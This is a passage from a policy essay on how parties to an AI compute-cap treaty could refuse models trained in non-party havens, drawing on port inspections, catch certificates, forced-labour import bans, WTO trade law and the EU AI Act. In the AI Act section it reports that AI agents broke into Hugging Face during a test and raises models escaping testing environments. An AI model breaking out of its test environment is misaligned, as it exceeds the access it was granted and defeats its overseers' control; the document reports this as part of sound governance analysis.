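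The Tokyo MoU, a similar arrangement for Asia and the Pacific, makes the stronger claim that inspections are proven to work. According to WorldPorts' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, it cites as proof the falling rate of casualties in its region and the strong correlation between casualties and detentions. This is weak evidence, because accidents and detentions would both fall if owners replaced old ships with new ones that had better navigation equipment, even if inspections had no effect. A better test would compare similar ships that inspectors visited at different times, and count the accidents and defects that followed.

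Inspection may also move bad ships to laxer ports. Detention rates differ widely between regions. The U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026) gives 0.85 percent for the United States, about a fifth of the Paris rate. IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025* gives 9.07 percent for the Black Sea, apparently counted per ship. Counted the same way, the Paris rate would be about 4.7 percent.

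These differences would arise if owners sent their worst ships to the Black Sea to avoid American and western European inspectors. They could also arise if older ships are more common on Black Sea routes, or if inspectors there detain ships for lesser faults. To show that ships moved, researchers would have to track where individual ships traded before and after a detention.

### Tankers that stay away

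The tankers that carry Russian oil in defiance of Western sanctions can escape port control altogether. A tanker can load at a Russian port, sail past the coasts of Denmark and France, and unload in Asia without entering a port whose authorities apply the Paris Memorandum. The coastal states it passes have much less power over it than a port state would, because foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through territorial waters.

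The Paris MoU warns of ships that operate outside legitimate oversight and cross its members' coastal waters without calling at their ports. These ships may be substandard, but they escape inspection. Port statistics can therefore look reassuring while the danger offshore grows. For example, oil tankers had a detention rate of only 2.68 percent in 2025, well below the average for all ships, but that figure covers only tankers that came into port.

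Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports that a growing number of ships operate with fraudulent registrations and certificates, and that the Paris authorities are drafting guidance on handling them. An inspector who doubts a ship's papers can check with the country whose flag it claims. A company that sells H under another name could likewise invent a history for it, but there is no registry of training runs to check that history against.

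The tankers can do without European ports because other countries buy the oil, just as some developers could do without customers in party countries. The Paris system works best on ships whose trade depends on the region's ports.

### Hosting companies as ports

Cloud companies, app stores and websites that host weights resemble ports in that a party to the agreement has authority over them. Inspections could also follow the Paris practice of concentrating on the riskiest cases. Hugging Face alone lists more than a million models, but most were trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors could begin with the largest models, especially those from developers known to have access to big clusters.

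Rating countries by their models' records would be less useful than rating flags by their ships' records. The Paris formula needs at least 30 inspections of a flag's ships in three years, and a haven might release only a few large models in that time. Trager and colleagues propose that auditors examine the government itself, which would avoid this problem.

The comparison is weakest at the inspection. An inspector who finds a ship without certificates can test its fire doors and look at its lifeboats, but one who has H's weights can't tell from their number how long the developer trained them. A common rule of thumb puts a language model's training computation at 6 × the number of weights × the number of pieces of text processed. For a model with 400 billion weights, 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 4 trillion pieces of text, and 10^26 FLOP to about 42 trillion. At two bytes per weight, the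 finished file is 800 gigabytes in both cases.

Longer training would normally make the model better, and an inspector could measure the improvement. But better data or a better training method can have the same effect, so a high score doesn't prove that the developer exceeded the cap. If the party had to pay compensation for every mistaken refusal, it would probably hesitate to act on such evidence. It could instead require developers of large models to prove that they complied, much as the Memorandum makes the owner prove undue delay. This would keep H out but also exclude honest developers whose governments can't or won't vouch for them.

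Detention has no good equivalent for AI models. Most ships that inspectors detain sail again after repairs, and bans are rare. A developer can't undo the computation used to train a finished model, so a party to the agreement would have to refuse a model trained outside it permanently or not at all. A permanent refusal is also hard to maintain. A banned ship keeps the same hull and identification number when its owner changes its name and flag, but fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights, so a simple comparison of files wouldn't connect the fine-tuned version with the original.

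Someone who has downloaded H may not need a host. An 800-gigabyte model would fill the memory of ten H100 chips, but compressed to a quarter of that size, it would fit on three. Most households couldn't afford the chips, but a company or a university easily could. Both setups are below the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft.

The offence of dumping oily waste at sea resembles exceeding a compute cap, because a ship can do it in mid-ocean and still arrive in port in perfect condition. MARPOL therefore depends on evidence from elsewhere. Under Article 6, a party may inspect a ship when another party sends sufficient evidence that it discharged harmful substances "in any place". The evidence then goes to the flag state, which decides whether to prosecute. For H, that decision would fall to the haven's government, which may have encouraged the training. UNCLOS allows the port state to bring a case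 itself, but the port state still needs the evidence. Authorities that control fish imports similarly ask for catch documents, because a legally caught tuna looks the same as an illegally caught one.

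## Import bans on illegally caught fish and goods made with forced labour

The European Union admits most imported sea fish only if a government has certified in writing that the boat caught it legally. The United States goes further with goods from Xinjiang, a region of western China where the authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other minorities. American customs officers assume that forced labour went into these goods unless the importer proves otherwise. Officers usually can't detect either offence by examining the goods, because it lies in how they were caught or made. A party that wanted to refuse model H would have the same difficulty.

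### How a catch certificate works

*Council Regulation (EC) No 1005/2008* (2008) bans imports into the EU of fish from illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing. Fishing is illegal if it breaks national laws or international obligations, and unreported if the crew conceals or misstates the catch. It can be unregulated if a boat flagged to a country outside a regional fisheries organisation breaks the organisation's rules in the waters it manages. The EU therefore refuses some fish caught in breach of rules that the boat's own country hasn't accepted. A compute-cap agreement could similarly define H's training as an offence, within any limits set by trade law.

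The exporter asks the boat's flag state to validate a certificate for the catch, and the importer submits it to the EU country where the fish will enter. The EU accepts a flag state's certificates only after that state has notified the European Commission, the EU's executive, that it has arrangements to control its fleet and that its officials can vouch for certificates and check them on request. This is close to self-certification, because the EU relies on the government's own assurance and withdraws its trust only if problems emerge. Under Trager's scheme, auditors would examine a government before members trusted it.

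Importers file the certificate and the transport details through an online system called CATCH, normally at least three working days before the fish arrives. National officials use risk to decide which filings to check. They must investigate if, for example, they doubt the seal or signature or have information that the boat broke the rules. They can inspect the fish, examine the companies' accounts and ask the flag state for help. The flag state has 15 days to reply and can get up to 15 more. Meanwhile, the fish stays off the market and the trader pays for storage.

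If the flag state confirms a breach, evades the questions or doesn't answer in time, the officials can refuse the shipment and confiscate it. A government therefore can't protect its exporters by staying silent. A party to a compute cap could apply the same rule to the haven's government. That government has no obligation to answer questions about H, but if it ignored them, its developer would lose access to the party's market.

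### Fish that passes through a factory

Boats often sell their catch to a factory in another country, and the factory fillets or cans it before export. In that case, the importer also needs a statement from the factory that lists the raw fish, the finished products and the quantities of each. The factory attaches the catch certificates, and the government of the factory's country endorses the statement.

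A factory that uses only part of a catch may attach a copy of the catch's certificate, and companies can use these copies to pass off more fish than the boat caught. The EU's auditors warned that the paper-based scheme increased the risk of fraud and, according to EUbusiness, found that no member state used the electronic system that the Commission had developed. According to the European Commission's *Illegal fishing*, importers and authorities have had to use that system, called CATCH, since January 10, 2026. It adds up the raw fish that importers claim under each certificate, so if a certificate covers 100 tonnes, companies in Spain and Poland can no longer each use it for 80 tonnes.

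CATCH still relies on figures that the factory reports. A factory could buy 100 tonnes of certified fish, get 40 tonnes of fillets from it and declare 50. It could then add 10 tonnes of fillets from 25 tonnes of illegal fish, and the weights in CATCH would match the certificate. An inspector at the factory might notice the mixing, but customs officers in Europe would have little evidence of it.

Nobody can count the forgeries that succeed, and the known cases are scattered. SGGP's *Around 4,455 fishing vessels fully updated information in HCMC* (2026) reports nine criminal cases in Ho Chi Minh City since 2024, for tampering with boats' trackers, organising illegal voyages and falsifying documents about the origin of seafood. The city issued 1,317 catch certificates over about the same period, but dividing one number by the other wouldn't give a forgery rate, because the nine cases include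 other offences and involve only people who were caught. The documents behind a certificate can also be false. A European Parliament summary of a Commission report mentions a non-EU country that granted fake fishing licences and later had to give up more than €2 million in fees.

The European Court of Auditors examined how the controls worked from 2014 to 2020 and found them "partially effective". The controls reduced the risk of illegal imports, but member states applied checks and sanctions unevenly. An importer with suspect fish could presumably choose a port with weaker checks.

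### Yellow and red cards

A certificate is unreliable if the government that validates it doesn't supervise its fleet, so the EU can also act against the whole country. The Commission first opens talks. If these fail, it issues a formal warning, or yellow card, with a list of reforms and a deadline. Trade continues during the warning, which the Commission may extend if the country is making progress but needs more time (Popescu and Chahri, 2017). If the country fails to reform, the Commission issues a red card and asks the EU's member governments to add the country to a list of non-cooperating countries.

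Officials then refuse fish from boats flying that country's flag, even if its national authorities have validated the certificates. Africanews' *Cameroonian fishery products banned in EU* (2023) describes this happening to Cameroon, which had become a flag of convenience. EU companies may not buy, own or operate fishing boats registered in a listed country, and existing owners have two months to request their boats' removal from the register. The registry therefore loses income, as does the fishing industry. Parties to a compute cap could similarly forbid their residents to invest in a haven cluster.

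The European Commission has formally warned 27 countries since November 2012, according to its *Commission notifies Senegal of need to step up fight*, and most made enough progress for it to lift the warning, known as a yellow card. EUbusiness reported that the Commission had issued seven red cards by January 2023. Four were still in force, against Cambodia, Cameroon, Comoros and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines.

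Most warned countries reformed, which is fairly good evidence that the threat works. But Agence Europe's *EU Court of Auditors calls on EU countries to do more* reports that the auditors regret that cards often go to countries that trade very little fish with the EU. Such a country loses almost nothing from a ban, and the same would be largely true of a haven that trained H for its own army.

Vietnam is a major seafood exporter, so it has much more to lose. The Commission gave it a yellow card in October 2017 and had inspected it four times by February 2026. Vietnam News Agency's *Vietnam intensifies efforts to have EC's "yellow card" on seafood exports lifted* describes a government programme of 123 tasks before the fifth inspection. In Ho Chi Minh City, 2,204 of the 2,227 boats longer than 15 metres now carry trackers. The card was still in force on October 13, 2026, when a deputy prime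 minister told officials to treat its removal as a particularly important political task, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam targets EC's IUU fishing 'yellow card' removal as top political priority* (2026).

So a warning can push a government into years of reform without settling whether the fish it exports were caught legally. Allowing years for reform makes some sense for fish, because each year brings a new catch that better supervision can protect. But a haven could train H within a year, and later reforms wouldn't undo the training.

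### The presumption against goods from Xinjiang

Section 307 of the Tariff Act of 1930 bans American imports of goods made with forced labour. Customs enforces it mainly by ordering its officers to hold particular goods, and it needs evidence of forced labour before issuing an order. Holland & Knight (2026) counts only four new orders in the first half of 2026 and five in all of 2025.

Such evidence is especially hard to gather in Xinjiang, where outside investigators can't interview workers freely. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, therefore puts the burden of proof on the importer. Customs presumes that forced labour went into any goods made "wholly or in part" in Xinjiang, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Updates Forced Labor Enforcement Statistics* explains, and keeps them out unless the importer disproves this (a "rebuttable presumption"). The act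 also covers the products of certain listed companies, wherever they make them.

The law sets no minimum share for "in part". The presumption applies to a shirt whether 2 percent or 100 percent of its cotton comes from Xinjiang, even if a factory in Vietnam sews it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forced Labor Enforcement Efforts Increasing* warns that customs may detain goods from a second country if their materials have a link to Xinjiang at any level of the supply chain. If a compute-cap agreement used the same wording, F would presumably count as made in part from H.

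An importer needs "clear and convincing evidence" to overcome the presumption, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Statistics*. In American law, this means considerably more than a 51 percent likelihood but less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The importer can request an applicability review to argue that the goods have no connection with Xinjiang or a listed company, or it can concede the connection and request an exception on the grounds that nobody was forced to work. Importers must file these requests online from January 21, 2026, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Launch of the Forced Labor Portal*.

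An exception is hard to win because the importer can't interview workers freely either. Showing that the materials came from somewhere else is usually more practical, but it requires records from every stage of production. For a cotton shirt, these might include orders, invoices, proof of payment and shipping documents that connect the shirt to its cloth, the cloth to its yarn and the yarn to particular bales of cotton. Production records also matter because they can be used to check quantities. A mill that bought 50 tonnes of Brazilian cotton can't have spun 80 tonnes of yarn from it.

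Customs published new guidance for importers on June 12, 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Recent Trade Actions by US Government Signal Renewed Focus on Forced Labor* (2026) describes the guidance's process maps and step-by-step explanations of what happens when officers detain or exclude a shipment. Holland & Knight advises companies to put the guidance into practice before that happens. An importer who waits may have to collect old records from suppliers several steps up the supply chain while the goods sit in a warehouse.

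### Few shipments get through

Customs may release a stopped shipment, deny it entry or leave the case pending. Figures for the law's first 18 months come from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg and from U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Enforcement Statistics* (2023). Later figures come from the law firms Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) and Holland & Knight. The American fiscal year starts in October.

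| Period | Source | Stopped | Released | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 to May 2023 | Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg | 4,269 | 1,608 (38%) | 679 (16%) |
| June 2022 to December 2023 | U.S. Customs and Border Protection | 6,315 | 2,724 (43%) | 2,547 (40%) |
| Fiscal year 2025 | Troutman Pepper Locke | about 7,325 | about 6.5% | – |
| October 2024 to April 2026 | Holland & Knight | 17,651 | – | 10,959 (62%) |

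The two most recent counts are inconsistent. If customs stopped 7,325 shipments in fiscal year 2025, it would have had to stop more than 10,000 in the next seven months to reach 17,651. Yet Holland & Knight considers enforcement in the two years generally similar. The 17,651 shipments it reports are worth $294.76 million, or about $17,000 each. Troutman Pepper Locke counts more than 18,000 shipments since 2022, worth about $3.81 billion, or about $210,000 each. The two firms are probably counting different things, so the totals should be treated with caution.

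The release rate fell from 43 percent by the end of 2023 to about 6.5 percent in fiscal year 2025. Customs may have become better at choosing suspicious shipments, or more importers may have given up because tracing would cost more than the goods were worth. Some cases may also have been pending. Troutman Pepper Locke points out that the public figures don't separate importers who rebutted the presumption from those who showed that the law didn't apply. We therefore can't tell from the figures how often importers meet the "clear and convincing" standard, and a refusal doesn't prove that a worker was coerced.

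Stopped shipments are also a tiny part of American trade, at $3.81 billion in about three and a half years against imports of more than $3 trillion a year. If the law has greatly reduced imports from Xinjiang, it must have done so mainly by persuading companies to change suppliers before they shipped anything. A compute cap would need to have the same effect on cloud companies and software firms, since officials could examine only a few of the models they use.

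There is less evidence on rerouting. Customs can stop goods from third countries, so assembling a product in Vietnam or Malaysia doesn't exempt it from the law. But these stops don't show that exporters moved production to avoid the law, because factories in those countries bought Chinese materials long before 2022. To find out whether exporters did, a researcher would have to compare shipments of materials from China to these factories, and of finished goods from the factories to the United States, before and after the law took effect.

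A manufacturer can also comply by using Xinjiang cotton only in clothes for other markets. American shops would then sell shirts made without Xinjiang cotton, but the number of people forced to pick cotton might hardly change. H's developer could similarly sell a small, legal model in party countries and H everywhere else.

### What the developer of a large model would have to prove

Drafters of environmental treaties have also considered banning products for how they were made. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, required its parties to study a ban on imports from non-parties of goods made with these chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards washed in a CFC solvent. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17*, the parties concluded in 1993 that "at this stage" a ban was "not feasible" and asked their technical panel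 to keep reviewing the question. The decision gives no reasons, but customs officers would have had little to test for on a circuit board with no solvent left on it.

The parties to a compute cap could presume that any large model from a non-party country was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and admit it only if the seller proved otherwise. They would then not have to prove a breach from the finished model. H's developer would have to forge its records or stay out of their markets. An honest developer would need records that it can produce and the authority can check. Without such records, the presumption would amount to a ban on all large models from non-party countries.

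Supply chains generate records that can be checked against each other because each sale involves at least two companies. If a mill invents an invoice for Brazilian cotton, the supplier's books and the bank's records won't match it. Training an AI model leaves fewer records with other companies. A developer that owns its chips can start a training run without making a new purchase, and it keeps the log of the run on its own computers.

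A developer does buy chips and electricity from outsiders, and the amounts it buys limit how much computation it can have done. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 800 H100s need about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. A developer that had only those chips for a year could therefore show that it had respected the cap, if it could also show that it hadn't rented others abroad. This wouldn't work for a developer with 8,000 H100s, because its electricity bill would be much the same whether it had trained H or ten models at the cap.

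The authority could borrow an idea from CATCH and keep accounts for each data centre that assign every hour of chip time to a particular model or other job. CATCH only has to enforce a maximum, because an exporter of illegal fish wants to claim more weight than the certificate allows, whereas a developer that exceeds the cap wants to report too little computation. The accounts would therefore have to cover all of a site's chip time, and inspectors would have to investigate any hours that were missing or assigned to vague purposes.

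Someone also has to vouch for the accounts. The flag state does this for a catch certificate, but the equivalent for H would be the haven's government, which may want H to sell. The parties could instead accept inspectors of their own choosing. A commercial developer might let them in to keep its customers, even if its government wouldn't sign anything. The inspectors would have to arrive early. An importer can sometimes reconstruct a supply chain from old invoices, but a developer that kept no reliable logs can't repeat a year of training to prove how large it was. The parties would therefore need to publish their record-keeping rules before developers began the runs that the parties wanted to judge.

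The presumption could help with derivatives too. F and D come from companies in party countries, so the authority can demand their records directly. If D's developer had deleted D's training text, the missing file would count against the developer, whereas under the ordinary burden of proof the deletion might protect it. The developer could still hand over different text and claim to have used that, which would be much harder to check than whether a file is missing.

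Requiring sellers to prove compliance keeps out more forbidden models than requiring the authority to prove a breach, but it also excludes some lawful ones. Suppose non-party countries produce 50 large models, 10 of which exceeded the cap. If the authority has to prove each breach and succeeds three times, seven forbidden models enter. If sellers have to prove compliance, all 10 forbidden models stay out unless their developers forge good enough records. But if only 25 of the 40 honest developers can prove compliance, 15 lawful models stay out too. Small laboratories would probably be overrepresented among those 15, since they can least afford auditors.

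## The shrimp dispute and the limits set by trade law

Banning imports because of how they were made, as the rules on fishing and forced labour do, may break a country's promises under international trade law. The World Trade Organization (WTO) settles disputes about these promises between its member governments. Its best-known dispute over such a ban concerned a US ban on shrimp caught in nets that also drowned sea turtles. The United States lost in 1998, changed how it ran the ban, and won in 2001 with the ban still in force. A ban on model H would face many of the same objections.

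### What the United States required

Turtles breathe air, so they drown if a shrimp net holds them underwater. A turtle excluder device is a trap door that lets turtles out of the net and keeps nearly all the shrimp in. Earthjustice's *World Trade Organization Rules Against U.S. Sea Turtle Protection Law*, a campaign group's account, puts the price at $50 to $400 per net and the reduction in turtle deaths at up to 97 percent.

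Regulations issued in 1987 required American trawlers to use the devices or tow their nets for less time. Two years later Congress passed Section 609, which banned imports of shrimp caught with gear that could harm turtles, unless the United States had certified the country the shrimp came from. To be certified, a country whose trawlers fished in waters with turtles had to show that it ran a programme comparable to the American one.

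The ban at first covered only 14 countries in the wider Caribbean and western Atlantic, which had three years to adapt. According to the WTO's *United States* (1998), an American court then ordered the government to apply the ban worldwide, and all other countries had four months to adapt. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. India estimated that it had 47,000 mechanised nets. Devices for all of these would have cost between $2.4 million and $19 million at Earthjustice's prices, but India would also have had to pass rules and police its fleet within the four months.

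### Why the ban failed and then survived

The main WTO treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), forbids most import bans. Article XX lists exceptions, and the WTO's appeal court, the Appellate Body, applies the article in two steps.

A ban must first serve one of the listed purposes, which include conserving "exhaustible natural resources". The complainants argued that this meant resources such as minerals. The Appellate Body answered that living species are exhaustible too, and it found the ban closely related to saving turtles. American boats faced the same requirement, so the ban was even-handed in principle. Because the turtles also swim through American waters, the judges didn't have to decide whether a country may use the exception to protect something entirely outside its territory.

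The second step concerns how a country applies its ban. Article XX rules out "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail", and here the United States lost on several counts:

- Officials in practice demanded essentially the American programme, whatever the conditions in the other country.
- They refused shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boat had used an approved device.
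- The United States had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no serious attempt with the four complainants before it imposed the ban. It also gave the 14 countries more technical help.
- Applicants had no hearing, and those who failed got no reasons and no appeal.

In 1991 a panel rejected an American ban on Mexican tuna caught in nets that killed dolphins. It feared that any country could otherwise refuse imports merely because the exporter had different policies. A second panel upheld parts of that ruling in 1994, but governments adopted neither report, according to a WTO explainer. The later shrimp ruling accepted that a country may in principle make access to its market depend on an exporter's policies.

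After its defeat, the United States kept Section 609 unchanged, but the State Department rewrote its guidelines so that a country could qualify with any programme "comparable in effectiveness", with or without the devices. Officials had to take local conditions into account. If a country seemed likely to fail, they had to tell it why and what it could do about it. The United States also began serious negotiations with countries around the Indian Ocean and in South-East Asia.

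Malaysia still objected, arguing that the United States had to conclude an agreement, not just negotiate one, and couldn't set the conditions for access on its own. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected both arguments in *United States* (2001). A duty to conclude an agreement would have let any exporter defeat the ban by refusing to sign. But the ban was lawful only as long as the United States continued to negotiate in good faith.

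### Whether a model is a good or a service

GATT covers goods, while services fall under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which is more lenient. Under GATS, a country has to open its market only in the services it lists in a schedule of commitments. If it has listed a service, a complete ban on that service counts as a quota of zero and breaks the commitment, as the Appellate Body held in a 2005 dispute over online gambling.

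Takemasa Sekine, in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, treats AI inside a vehicle or a robot as part of a good, and AI that supplies information directly to a customer as a service. Products that can be sold in either form are harder to classify. A driver can buy a navigation system as a separate device or as a phone app, for example, and it is not settled which treaty applies. Trager and colleagues note that it is debatable whether trade law covers AI at all, since it contains no specific commitments on AI. They assume that it does, because the Appellate Body has applied older commitments to new technologies.

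For model H, the position is probably as follows:

| How H reaches the customer | Treaty | Would a ban need an exception? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a car or a toy | GATT | Probably |
| As weights on a disk | GATT, though some would apply GATS | Probably |
| As a paid download | Disputed | Depends on the treaty |
| As a free download | Perhaps neither | Unclear |
| Through an API | GATS | Yes, if the party has listed the service |

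Trade law may protect the free download least, because nobody sells anything. A party would still be wise to write one rule for all five. If it banned the disk but allowed the API, the haven's government could ask what danger the ban was meant to prevent.

### Parties and non-parties

Both treaties require most-favoured-nation treatment. If a country gives an advantage to one WTO member's product, it must give the same advantage to like products from every other member. Under GATS, the requirement applies even to most services that the country hasn't listed. A rule that admits models from parties and refuses models from non-parties directly conflicts with this requirement.

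Suppose a developer in the haven's country trains a small model with 10^24 FLOP, well under the cap, and a developer in a party country trains an almost identical one. If the parties refuse only the first model, they repeat the American mistake of turning away shrimp caught with approved nets. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme has this problem because it refuses all AI from an uncertified country. In their appendix on trade law, they consider such restrictions compatible with the treaties at first sight, but they don't discuss the shrimp ruling.

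A rule that refuses every model trained above 10^25 FLOP, wherever the developer trained it, is easier to defend. The haven's government could still argue that H is "like" some permitted model, since trade panels mostly compare what products are and what people use them for. It could also argue that a neutral rule discriminates in practice if it only ever blocks foreign developers' models. Sekine assumes that the EU's AI Act doesn't discriminate because its text treats all countries alike, but he warns that such a rule may still discriminate in effect. The parties could reply, fairly convincingly, that their own developers could have trained a model like H but gave up the chance.

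That answer is weaker if the parties make exceptions at home. MIRI's draft, for instance, would let people keep using large models that predate the agreement. If American companies could still sell their older models while the parties refused H, the cap would protect established firms from a new competitor. A common cut-off date would help, though a country with no large models before that date could fairly object that it gained nothing from the exemption.

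Model F raises the same issue. If the parties refused H but let a domestic company sell a fine-tuned copy of it, they would be excluding the foreign developer while keeping its product. Extending the ban to F and D makes it easier to defend under trade law, although it also makes the ban harder to enforce.

### Proving that a ban is necessary

The exception that justified the shrimp ban doesn't fit H, which wouldn't conserve a natural resource. The parties would probably rely on the exceptions for protecting human life or health, which appear in both treaties. GATS also has one for public order. These exceptions are stricter, because a health measure has to be "necessary", whereas a conservation measure only has to relate to its purpose.

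Trager and colleagues list four considerations in the necessity test: how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. They think the dangers of AI easily make the goal important enough, and that controls based on internationally agreed standards would probably pass the test if they reduced the risk. Sekine is more cautious and considers necessity the biggest hurdle for the EU's AI Act, because a rule that keeps products off the market must be shown to contribute enough to its purpose to justify the restriction.

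A complete ban on H would face the same hurdle. If anyone can download H from a website in a non-party country, the haven's lawyers will say that the ban achieves little. As an alternative, they will also propose testing H for dangerous abilities and admitting it if it passes. The parties could reply that they want to remove the reward for training such models, and that testing a finished model comes too late to do that.

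This reply depends on the question the Appellate Body left open in 1998. Turtles migrate through American waters, but H's training takes place entirely inside the haven. The parties would need to show that the danger crosses borders, for instance because thieves could copy the weights or the developer could lose control of the model. Both are plausible, but a panel would want evidence, and the haven could find experts who disagree.

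An international agreement would strengthen the parties' case but not settle it. According to a version of the WTO's explainer archived in 2009, about 20 environmental agreements had provisions that can affect trade, and no one had yet challenged a measure taken under any of them. The WTO's committee on trade and environment was more worried about a country using such an agreement against a government that hadn't signed it. The haven's government would also be a non-signatory.

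Trager and colleagues would have their proposed International AI Organization set the standards, because the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade in goods relies heavily on international standards. But that agreement counts a standards body as international only if it is open to all WTO members, so standards set by a body that excluded some of them would carry less weight.

### The design with the best chance

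The ban would have the best chance of surviving a trade-law challenge if it applied to models from all countries, including the parties' own, and let a developer qualify even if its government refused to join the agreement. The authority would have to give reasons for a refusal and allow an appeal. Before enforcing the ban, the parties would also have to negotiate seriously with the government of a country outside the agreement, ideally offering it the same time to adjust and technical help as everyone else.

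Judging whether safeguards are comparable is harder. Under the revised shrimp rules, a country could protect turtles in its own way. The haven's government might similarly argue that it tests models thoroughly and guards their weights, so that H at 10^26 FLOP is as safe as a party's model at 10^25. If the parties refused to consider this argument, they would be insisting on their own programme, as the United States did before 1998, but considering it might require them to admit H.

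Governments could avoid this by arguing that no known safeguard makes up for ten times the computation. MIRI's governance team would presumably agree. Governments that see the cap as a rough measure of risk would find this harder to argue, especially if they had allowed similar models before the agreement. A system of safety conditions is therefore easier to defend under trade law than a strict cap.

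### Security claims and the missing appeal court

Both treaties also have security exceptions, so some governments would dismiss this whole analysis. The central words, quoted by Trager and colleagues, let a country take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. If each government is the only judge of its own security, the parties can refuse H without showing that the ban is fair or effective.

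WTO panels haven't accepted that reading. In 2019 a panel upheld Russian restrictions on goods in transit from Ukraine, but it insisted on checking for itself whether there was a war or "other emergency in international relations", as the exception requires. According to Sekine, the panel's definition includes armed conflict and heightened tension or crisis but not mere political or economic differences. He concludes that this part of the exception wouldn't cover the EU's AI Act in peacetime. He considers the clauses on supplies for the military and on duties under the United Nations Charter more promising. The Charter clause might apply if the Security Council ordered states to refuse models like H, though any of its five permanent members could veto such an order.

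Later panels also rejected some security claims. In 2020 one accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but found that it didn't explain the Saudi failure to prosecute a pirate television broadcaster. In December 2022 panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium, and of a rule that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China".

The panel stage didn't settle the dispute over those American measures, because the United States appealed. It had blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body for years, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear appeals. A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal and leave the case without a binding result. The European Union, China and other members have agreed to use arbitration among themselves instead, but the United States has not.

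Even a working court would be slow. More than three years passed between the first complaint about shrimp and the deadline for the United States to comply, and the ban stayed in force throughout. A haven with 8,000 H100s could train H three times in that period. China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States has since added more, including the November 2026 rule on remote access. Domestic free-speech objections may be a greater obstacle to an American ban on weights than trade law.

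The sceptics are therefore mostly right about the largest powers. Trade law matters more to the middle-power coalition that eva_b describes, since many of its likely members depend on exports and would accept arbitration. If a member lost a case and kept its ban, the haven's government could ask the WTO for permission to raise tariffs on that member's goods. A carefully designed ban would reduce that risk, unless the haven were in a country powerful enough to raise tariffs without the WTO's permission.

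## The EU AI Act's conditions for models trained anywhere

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already sets conditions for large AI models from every country. Its threshold of 10^25 FLOP is the same as the cap supposed for models H, F and D, but a developer that exceeds the threshold only has to disclose more and take more precautions. H's developer could train H with ten times that amount in a country outside any agreement, meet the Act's conditions and sell H in the EU.

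### How a foreign developer comes under the Act

One chapter of the Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Sekine quotes the Act's definition of a provider, which covers anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name. Under Article 2, the duties apply whether or not the provider is based in the EU.

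Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. An annotated copy of the law, Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, defines making available as supplying a model for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. H's developer would therefore be subject to the Act if it sold API access to a Spanish hospital, and probably also if it published the weights for European companies to download. If the haven's government gave H away for prestige, its lawyers could argue that this wasn't a commercial activity.

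The Act's duties apply only to models released in the EU. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

This limit became a practical problem in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, says the Act covers a model's entire lifecycle, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). The text of the Act partly supports her, since a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, which may be long before training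 ends. But this requirement seems to help only with models that developers intend to release in the EU.

Another rule stops companies from avoiding the Act by running AI abroad and importing the results. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For EU Businesses Using China-Based AI Services* explains that Article 2(1)(c) covers a user outside the EU if the output is "used in the Union". If a Spanish company's subsidiary in the haven ranked job applicants with a system built on H and sent the ranking to Madrid, the Act would apply to the subsidiary. Its duties would depend on the system's use in hiring, not on the use of H in particular.

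### What the developer has to document

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the most advanced capabilities. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can put a smaller model in the same class. Apart from such cases, the duties are as follows:

| Duty | Closed model below 10^25 FLOP | Open-source model below 10^25 FLOP | Any model above 10^25 FLOP |
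|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the developer is elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, security and incident reports | No | No | Yes |

The technical documentation has to state how much computation the developer used for training, how long the training took and where the data came from. Enforcing a compute cap would require much the same record. But the developer writes the documentation, and the Act doesn't require anyone to check it against the data centre's logs.

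A developer from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before releasing a model there. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If it has reason to believe that the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives the authorities someone in the EU to question, but a representative such as a law firm is unlikely to know how long the developer ran its chips in a country outside the agreement.

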